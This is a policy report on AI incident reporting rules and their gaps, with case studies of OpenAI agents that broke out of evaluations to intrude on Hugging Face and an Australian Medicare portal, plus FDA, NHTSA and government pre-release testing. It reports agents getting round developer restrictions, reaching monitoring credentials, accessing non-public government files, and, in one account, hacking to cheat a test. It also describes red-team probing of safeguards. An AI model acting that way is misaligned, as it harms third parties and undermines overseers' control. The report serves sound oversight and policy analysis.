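In California, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the deception category, since nobody died or was injured. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The attack happened during an evaluation, though not one designed to provoke deception. The most difficult condition is that the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and they doubt that an attack with limited financial damage does so.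 They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the technical report came out. According to Axios' summary of that report, the agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This strengthens the argument that the agents subverted the developer's monitoring, although access to the credentials doesn't show that the agents used them. It remains doubtful that the attack met the condition about catastrophic risk. If the attack qualified, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, had the RAISE Act been in force.

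Axios also reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach. This is the best evidence in this case for reporting near misses, because none of the four rules could apply until the agents had reached another company's servers.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, ran a public website with statistics on spending by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI research team had asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, in Australian time, from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

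- **19 June (18 June in the United States):** The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, turns to the Medicare portal and retrieves both public and non-public files.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
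- **11 September:** Staff see the email during their daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw, rates the impact as "low", informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The offices of the prime minister and other ministers hear of the breach, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute.
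- **22 September:** OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, but the tabled documents contradict this. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) also contradicts it, because a count of 84 days fits only 18 June.

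If the clock started on 12 August, New York's reporting deadline would have been 15 August, the Code's 17 August and California's 27 August. OpenAI's email therefore came 24 days after the Code's deadline and two weeks after California's. But it is doubtful that any of the three rules applied. The agent was again an internal one, and New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. California requires a report only if there is an injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer. The Code requires the breach to be serious, and the agent had reached aggregate health statistics, internal file names and program settings but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records. However, it had also created a file on a government server, which a regulator might well consider serious regardless of the data it reached.

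Even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Brussels or Sacramento. The reporting provisions in the four rules do not require a developer to notify an organisation hacked by its AI system, and Australia has not yet passed its planned AI safety legislation. Services Australia therefore depended on OpenAI's good will for the warning it most needed, that its portal had a flaw.

The time limits would also have left most of the delay unchanged. OpenAI took 55 of the 84 days to notice the intrusion and 29 to write the email, and every deadline in the four rules starts only after the developer or deployer has learned something about the incident. A company that searches its logs slowly therefore cannot miss a deadline before it finds the incident. A duty to search would address this, for example by requiring companies to review, within a fixed number of days, every run in which an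 agent left its permitted area.

The government is partly to blame for what came next. Its security staff did not detect the intrusion, and the email went to an inbox that they checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its protocols were not good enough. But the agency and its minister took a further nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A duty to report incidents needs both a deadline and staff who monitor the address where reports arrive.

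### The OECD framework and news databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to make reports from different countries comparable. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 things to record about an AI incident, such as when it happened, what harm followed, whom it affected and what the system was doing. A few are compulsory and the rest are optional. The OECD has no power to collect such reports, so the framework works only if national authorities build its fields into their forms. The Commission refers to it in connection with its draft guidance on Article 73. A shared form would let Spain and Canada combine their figures, but it would not settle which events to report, which is where the four rules differ most.

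The OECD separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly follow. Hazards include the near misses that the laws leave out. The OECD uses these terms in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database that gathers news stories and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Public databases built from news stories can include events that no law covers, but they depend on what journalists write.

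The OECD's monitor has three entries on the Hugging Face attack, which give two accounts of its cause. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), dated 21 July, describes models that hacked the platform to cheat on a test. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (OECD, 2026) combines the attack with cases at Meta and Anthropic. *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) attributes the break-in to trials of a product feature that lets a model work for days without supervision. A researcher who counted entries would count the attack three times and miss that the Meta and Anthropic cases were separate incidents. Reports required by law would avoid most of these problems, because the company that ran the model states the cause and updates a single file, but so far outsiders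 cannot read them.

### Why authorities hear of too few incidents

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents reaches an authority, but the events of 2026 suggest that it is small. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta did not disclose that their own models had hacked real systems during testing until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Outside researchers discovered the German wiki, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old logs. These companies are among the largest developers and have large security teams. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model may have nobody checking for incidents.

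Ordinary harms are even harder to find. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with the illness, and a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved. Members of the public in California and New York can report a critical safety incident, but the definitions of such an incident would exclude nearly all ordinary harms, and the state offices have to review developers' reports but not the public's.

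An authority could estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing the reports it receives with a news database. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch. If companies file 40 reports in a year and a database lists 30 incidents of the same kind, with 10 appearing in both, then the database contains a quarter of the reported incidents. If its 30 entries are also a quarter of all incidents, the total is 120. The two lists together contain 60, so another 60 appear on neither. The method assumes that whether a company reports an incident is unrelated to whether the press finds out about it. In practice, serious incidents tend to reach both lists, and press coverage prompts companies to file. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, though it would still be better than any figure that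 exists now.

### Confidential reports or public ones

Companies will report more if a report doesn't hurt them. The Code's preamble accordingly states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this with EU data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts that the principle will hold. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a duty begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company gains by assessing less. They would therefore set minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies pool and anonymise some reports.

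The Medicare case shows why a company might hesitate to look for incidents and report them. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records and then told the agency, and Albanese responded with an inquiry that would examine, among other things, whether the company could face criminal charges. A rival with similar runs in its archive might decide it is safer not to search. But Albanese objected to the delay and the generic email address, and a government can limit penalties to companies that report late.

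Secrecy also has drawbacks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public may never see California's reports and that it is unclear what will follow from them. The state will publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries will start a year later. Anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small industry. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, so a description detailed enough to be useful to other developers would often identify the company.

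Public accounts of an incident can also improve the investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, academics, independent critics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly discussed how well the agents had been contained and what instructions they had received. Arnold and Llerena expect this discussion to improve the investigation, because most of the people able to ask such questions work outside government. They also want authorities to pass reports to those who can act on them, including federal agencies, allied governments and companies with the same weakness.

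Governments may have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, while the minister's staff worried that the company would announce it first. Some of this caution was prudent, since officials were still checking their logs. But the agreement would also have let an agency that had missed an intrusion for almost three months help decide when the public learned of it.

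OpenAI's framework, published on 16 September, allows for delay. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible, and the company decides when that is. Delay is reasonable while a flaw is unrepaired, because a description could help attackers. That reason no longer applies once someone has repaired the flaw or, as in Australia, switched the system off. A law could tie the publication date to the repair, which an authority can verify, instead of leaving the date to a company and an agency that may both prefer to say nothing.

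## Monitoring AI medical devices and automated vehicles

Duties to report incidents are older for medical devices and automated vehicles than for AI systems in general. The FDA published its current reporting rules for medical devices in 1995, and the US road safety regulator has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021. Both regulators keep public databases, and researchers have used the FDA's to show where reporting fails.

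### Reports on AI devices in medicine

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,357 AI devices that the FDA has cleared for sale, 78% of them in radiology. Most took the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that patients do better with it. Much of the evidence about how these devices perform can therefore come only after they are on sale.

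Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if action is needed to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily. The reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

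*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes from patient samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in their own table the five product types with the most reports account for 87%. Most AI devices have no reports. The two leading products may not be worse than the others, since their makers may report more diligently.

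The reports that do arrive are often incomplete, and more so for AI devices than for medical devices in general.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure is doubtful because the counts that Babic and colleagues print beside it come to 65%, but even 65% is well above the figure for other devices. The missing location matters most, because an algorithm trained on patients in one hospital may perform badly in another, and nobody can look for that pattern in reports that omit the location.

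Very little in the database clearly describes an algorithm error. Babic and colleagues did not count such reports, but the reports they read closely describe other problems. Both reports classed as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and according to the reports, neither death had a known connection with it. Some of the monitor's 231 "malfunctions" were user mistakes, such as inserting an expired cartridge. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by number of reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

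Recalls show the same weakness. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing about 22 of the 43. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some. But if the figure is roughly right, about half of the recalls began with something other than a public report, perhaps the manufacturer's own checks.

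Ren and colleagues also compared recall rates by the evidence available at authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. The gap shrinks after adjustment for other features. Devices with missing information then had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them (12 devices), how the software operated (11) and the output (10).

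### How a detector can get worse without changing

Reports on individual patients are a poor way to detect performance drift, the gradual loss of usefulness that participants in the NIST workshops described. Suppose a hospital uses an AI detector to find a lung disease on scans. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it raises no alarm for 95% of those who don't. The hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, and at first one in ten has the disease. A few years later, a vaccine has cut that share to one in a hundred.

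| | Disease in 10% of patients | Disease in 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of these) | 450 | 495 |
| All alarms | 1,350 | 585 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |

The general formula for the last row, where *p* is the share of patients with the disease, is:

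share of true alarms = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The software is identical in both years and its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but 85% of its alarms are now false. Doctors who notice this may start to ignore the alarms, including the 90 a year that are correct.

No adverse event report would reveal the change. Missed cases, which are the most likely to harm someone and so to be reported, fall from 100 to 10. False alarms rise by only a tenth, and a single false alarm is not a malfunction, since nobody expects a detector to be perfect. The detector would seem to be getting safer, judging by its adverse events. Babic and colleagues make the same point with a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but nobody could prove that from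 a single patient's result.

In the invented example, the disease became rarer. Babic and colleagues discuss two other kinds of change, which can worsen the sensitivity and specificity themselves. In covariate shift, the patients differ from those in the training data, as when a tool trained on obese younger men is used on older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the disease changes, which could happen when a hospital in California adopts a triage tool built on data from patients in New York. The FDA's reporting system has no category for either.

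To notice any of these changes, a regulator would need to know how many patients the device examined, how many alarms it raised, and what follow-up tests found in a sample of patients, including some for whom it raised no alarm. Babic and colleagues ask for less. They want manufacturers to tell the FDA every three months whether they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. This would be an easy improvement, though a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about.

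### Updates agreed in advance, and newer rules

A manufacturer that finds drift will want to change the software, but a significant change to a cleared device ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to seek authorisation for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it keeps to the plan.

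The maker of the lung detector could use such a plan to raise the threshold for an alarm. If this increased specificity to 99% but cut sensitivity to 80%, the detector would produce 80 true alarms and 99 false ones among 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease. About 45% of alarms would then be true instead of 15%, but the detector would miss 20 cases instead of 10. A good plan would state beforehand how many extra missed cases are acceptable, because a company under commercial pressure to reduce false alarms isn't the best judge of that afterwards.

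In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on detecting drift in AI-enabled medical devices, with replies due by 1 December (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). The topics included performance measures, sources of data after sale, how people interact with the device, and what should trigger a response (In Compliance, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025) was a request for views and expressly did not set out proposed or final expectations for manufacturers. In June 2026 Ren and colleagues still recommended a unified surveillance framework as a future step.

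Great Britain's law goes further, though it applies to medical devices generally. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to run a surveillance system for each device under a written plan. They must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health, and must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. This duty to report trends comes closer to covering drift than anything in the American reporting rules. It would probably still not cover the lung detector, whose false alarms rose by a tenth while its missed cases fell.

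### The crash reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered named companies to report crashes directly. The order was meant to fill gaps in older rules, which required some manufacturers to report certain deaths and injuries every three months, but only after someone had claimed that the vehicle was defective. Those reports also did not identify automated vehicles.

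The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report just because the software handed control back to the driver right before impact.

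If a robotaxi hits and slightly injures a cyclist on Monday 1 June and the operator learns of it that day, the operator must report it by Saturday 6 June. The same five-day limit applies to crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or, for automated driving systems, a vehicle being towed away. If the robotaxi instead scrapes a parked car and does $400 of damage, the report is due by 15 July. If another driver bumps into the stationary robotaxi and does $400 of damage, the operator does not have to report it.

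An allegation in a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting deadline, even if the company has not verified the crash and accepts no blame. This leaves much less room for argument than the EU's test of a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. A late or untruthful report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

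The amendment in force since 16 June 2025 reduced the burden on companies. Previously they had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file a report every month even when nothing had happened. They had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, and several companies often reported the same one. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defend the longer deadline by arguing that staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that companies usually called or wrote immediately after a notable crash. That is a fair argument for the deadline, but dropping some minor crashes is a greater loss, because a car that stops in the wrong place and gets hit may be behaving badly, as NHTSA partly concedes. Like the drafters of the AI incident laws, the agency declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden.

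NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order. The agency expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and about 5,400 on automated driving systems. The agency says the Level 2 estimate matches what it has received under the new rules. It intends to turn the order, which would otherwise lapse in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

These totals cannot show which cars are safer because the order doesn't ask for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel. NHTSA refused requests to add mileage, saying that the order exists to give early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counted 14 crashes from the public files, but readers could not tell from those files whether that was a high number for the miles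 driven.

Crash reports are more complete for some kinds of car than for others. Robotaxis carry many sensors and belong to fleets whose operators monitor them closely. Cars with Level 2 systems mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically can therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars do not.

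Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, as Tesla did until 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the accounts, once public, showed that a remote employee had been driving the robotaxi in at least two crashes. One of these drivers had driven onto a kerb and hit a metal fence, a crash that a reader without the written account would have blamed on the software.

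### From crash reports to a recall

Avride, a start-up that develops self-driving cars, began carrying passengers in Dallas through Uber in December 2025. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into its driving system because of 16 crash reports that companies had filed under the order. The crashes happened in Dallas and Austin, in a fleet of about 200 vehicles, and caused one injury. In these crashes, the cars changed lanes badly or failed to respond properly to other vehicles. The agency thought this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" (Shepardson, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas*).

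On 19 August Avride notified NHTSA of a recall covering 223 vehicles. Avride reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the system could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence" in some situations and so fail to prevent a collision. Avride counts 21 incidents behind the investigation, not 16. NHTSA acknowledged the recall a week later in *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). The remedy was a free software update.

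The recall came 105 days after the investigation opened and about eight months after the earliest incidents. That is slow for a fleet carrying passengers, but the link between the reports and the remedy is clear, which is rarely true of medical device reports. No single crash was serious enough to prove a defect, but the agency could see the pattern because every report named the driving system and described the manoeuvre.

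Recalls of this kind seldom involve returning a car. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they crossed lane lines near junctions. It had already updated every vehicle in use on public roads when it filed the notice, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) describes Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed motorway construction zones and keep driving at speed.

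NHTSA also learns of possible problems from public petitions. In September 2026 a member of the public petitioned the agency about Tesla robotaxis that allegedly exceeded the speed limit in school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). Nobody had crashed, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have required a report. The US government is also working on requirements for automated vehicles' behavior on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

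### The two systems side by side

| | AI medical devices (FDA) | Automated driving (NHTSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals | 106 named manufacturers and operators |
| What triggers a report | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | A crash of a specified kind with the system on in the previous 30 seconds |
| Time limit | 30 days; 5 if urgent action is needed | 5 days; the middle of the next month for lesser crashes |
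| Completeness | Event date missing from 32% of reports, location from all | Detailed for robotaxi fleets, patchy for private cars, some accounts withheld |
| Exposure | Number of patients unknown | Number of vehicles and miles not collected, though investigators can ask |
| Action | 43 of 903 devices recalled by August 2024, 22 of them with no public report found | Investigations and software recalls, some traceable to the reports |

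The main advantage of the road system is that companies can easily tell which events to report. A crash is visible, and a company can tell whether its software was on without deciding whether the software was at fault. A hospital that reports a missed diagnosis has to work out whether the algorithm, the scanner, the analyst or the patient's own use of the device caused it, and the FDA often receives the report before anyone knows. Road reports are also easier to act on because one company usually controls both the software and the fleet.

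Neither regulator routinely collects the data on total use that it would need to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA can make a reasonable case for this, since a badly executed lane change is a defect whether it happens once in a thousand miles or once in a million. The case is weaker for medical devices, because a detector that is wrong 5% of the time may be working as intended, and only an error rate can show when it no longer is.

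### What could apply to chatbots

The most useful feature to copy for chatbots would be a reporting requirement that applies regardless of fault. A regulator could require developers to report any allegation, whether in a complaint, a lawsuit or the press, that a user died or went to hospital after acting on a chatbot's advice. Developers would not have to decide first whether the advice was the cause. Many reports would turn out to be unfounded, as with the two deaths in the glucose monitor's records, so staff would need time to investigate them. Naming the companies that must report, as NHTSA does, would also suit chatbots, because a handful of developers run the most popular ones.

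The quarterly notices that Babic and colleagues propose for medical devices may suit chatbots even better, because developers update chatbots often and people keep finding new uses for them. Public files like NHTSA's would also help, but the written accounts would need much heavier editing because conversations are harder to anonymise than crash reports.

The 30-second window has no good equivalent for chatbots, because a chatbot's developer rarely sees the harm that follows bad advice, while a car's sensors record the moment of impact. A regulator could choose a longer window and count any conversation about the same symptoms in the previous month. But hospitals would also have to file reports, as they do for medical devices, and their staff would have to ask patients about chatbots.

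Sensitivity and specificity don't apply to a chatbot as a whole either, because it has no single task with a known right answer, but a regulator could measure them for a few chosen tasks. For example, the regulator could track how often a chatbot tells people with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance, and how often it tells people with a tension headache to do the same. Doctors would still need to judge a sample of real conversations, and the results wouldn't cover any other tasks.

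Regulators should find it easier to measure the use of chatbots than of cars or scanners. The company that runs a chatbot already records every message, so a law could require it to report total use, a figure that neither the FDA nor NHTSA routinely collects. Developers could also fix problems faster, because they can change a hosted model for all its users at once, much as Zoox updated its fleet. Neither advantage applies to models with published weights.

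## Government testing of models before release, by agreement with developers

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain test AI models before release to learn, for example, whether a model can plan a cyberattack before the public can use it. Neither can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so they can test one only if the developer agrees.

### One test from start to finish

In the United States, CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover research and testing before and after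 release. NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum time for testing or any duty to fix what testers find or to publish.

In mid-March the developer supplies the model, often in a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers who also want to know whether the safeguards work need a second version with them switched on.

Some of the testing can take place in classified environments. One likely reason is that test questions can be dangerous or secret, for instance if they draw on an unpublished flaw in widely used software. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

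Testers often have little time. If our developer waits until 24 March to hand the model over, the testers will have about a week, as did the outside testers of Claude whom Charnock and colleagues studied, and the developer will have almost no time to respond to their findings before the launch.

The testers then tell the developer what they found. The developer may retrain the model, tighten a filter, postpone the launch or do nothing, since NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements". On 31 March the developer releases the model, and the agreement gives CAISI no power to stop it.

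The public may hear nothing about a test. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover tests after release, so the total doesn't show how many took place beforehand. NIST doesn't say how many evaluations led a developer to change anything.

CAISI used to publish some of its results. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped, according to the Associated Press story on the office's independence. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Some critics fear that officials close to the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think ties to the White House could bring it money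 and influence.

The office still issues some guidance. In October, under its new name, CAISSI, it joined two security agencies in issuing the voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The practices also apply to tests, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in one. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several of them, such as running agents on computers that are used once and then discarded, allowing connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and assessing the risks before each evaluation. Government testers who work with safeguards removed have as much reason to follow this advice as developers do.

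### The executive order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements with developers can cover any danger the two sides choose to examine. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and in June President Trump issued a separate order on cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

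A developer first asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners.

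The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer wants to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 July and to everyone else on 1 August, government access could begin on 1 June. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which would have moved the start to 2 April. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, which would have moved it to 17 June.

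The order's 30-day maximum is about as long as the 20-business-day minimum that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer who offered only three days would therefore still be acting within the order. The order also bars using this part of it to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The framework is secret. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents, and the administration planned to discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not released it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read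 it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have secure buildings and skilled staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money.

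Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which seems the easier request to grant. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. An attacker would probably learn much less from the rules that decide which hospital or bank gets early access.

### Whether the American arrangement is voluntary

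Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August) argues that no developer could treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

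The evidence for this is mostly the order of events. OpenAI has said that it acted at the government's request, but nobody has shown that officials threatened it. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch cannot easily refuse a request, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike. Conner gives the example of a president who delays one company's model while approving that of a rival in which his family has invested.

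The dispute could affect testing by changing what developers are willing to show. Under the agreements with CAISI, a company hands over a version of its model that is more dangerous than the one it will sell. If the results can lead to a ban on the product, the company's lawyers will probably advise it to hand over less.

### AISI's access and the repairs that followed

AISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. The institute says it has found dozens of vulnerabilities. That total is hard to judge on its own, but in September 2025 OpenAI published an account of one collaboration that describes what happened to the findings.

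In May of that year, AISI had started trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against people using its models to help make biological weapons. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the internal models that watch for misuse, none of which ordinary customers get.

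The testers looked for ways past OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the testers tried again. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of the classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous requests. The testing lasted months and OpenAI did not tie it to a single launch, which left time for more rounds of repair than a week with a finished model would have allowed.

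OpenAI also reports that CAISI staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released product by attacking it. They found two flaws that, combined with a method of hijacking the agent, could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

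Both cases are good evidence that government testers can find problems that a well-funded developer has missed. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because OpenAI chose which cases to describe and had an incentive to pick ones that ended well. The CAISI case also shows that testers can find some flaws only when they have the whole product, including its browser and a logged-in user, and the whole product may not exist until close to launch.

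### The dispute of autumn 2026

AISI depends on the consent of American companies, and in September 2026 it became clear that it also depends on the American government.

- **September:** AISI states in a published letter that Anthropic has made clear that no organisation outside the United States has access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a story from Bloomberg.
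- **22 September:** Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- **24 September:** Politico reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies have finished their own reviews.
- **11 October:** The Telegraph reports that the administration has dropped the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relates.
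- **12 October:** Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announces that AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

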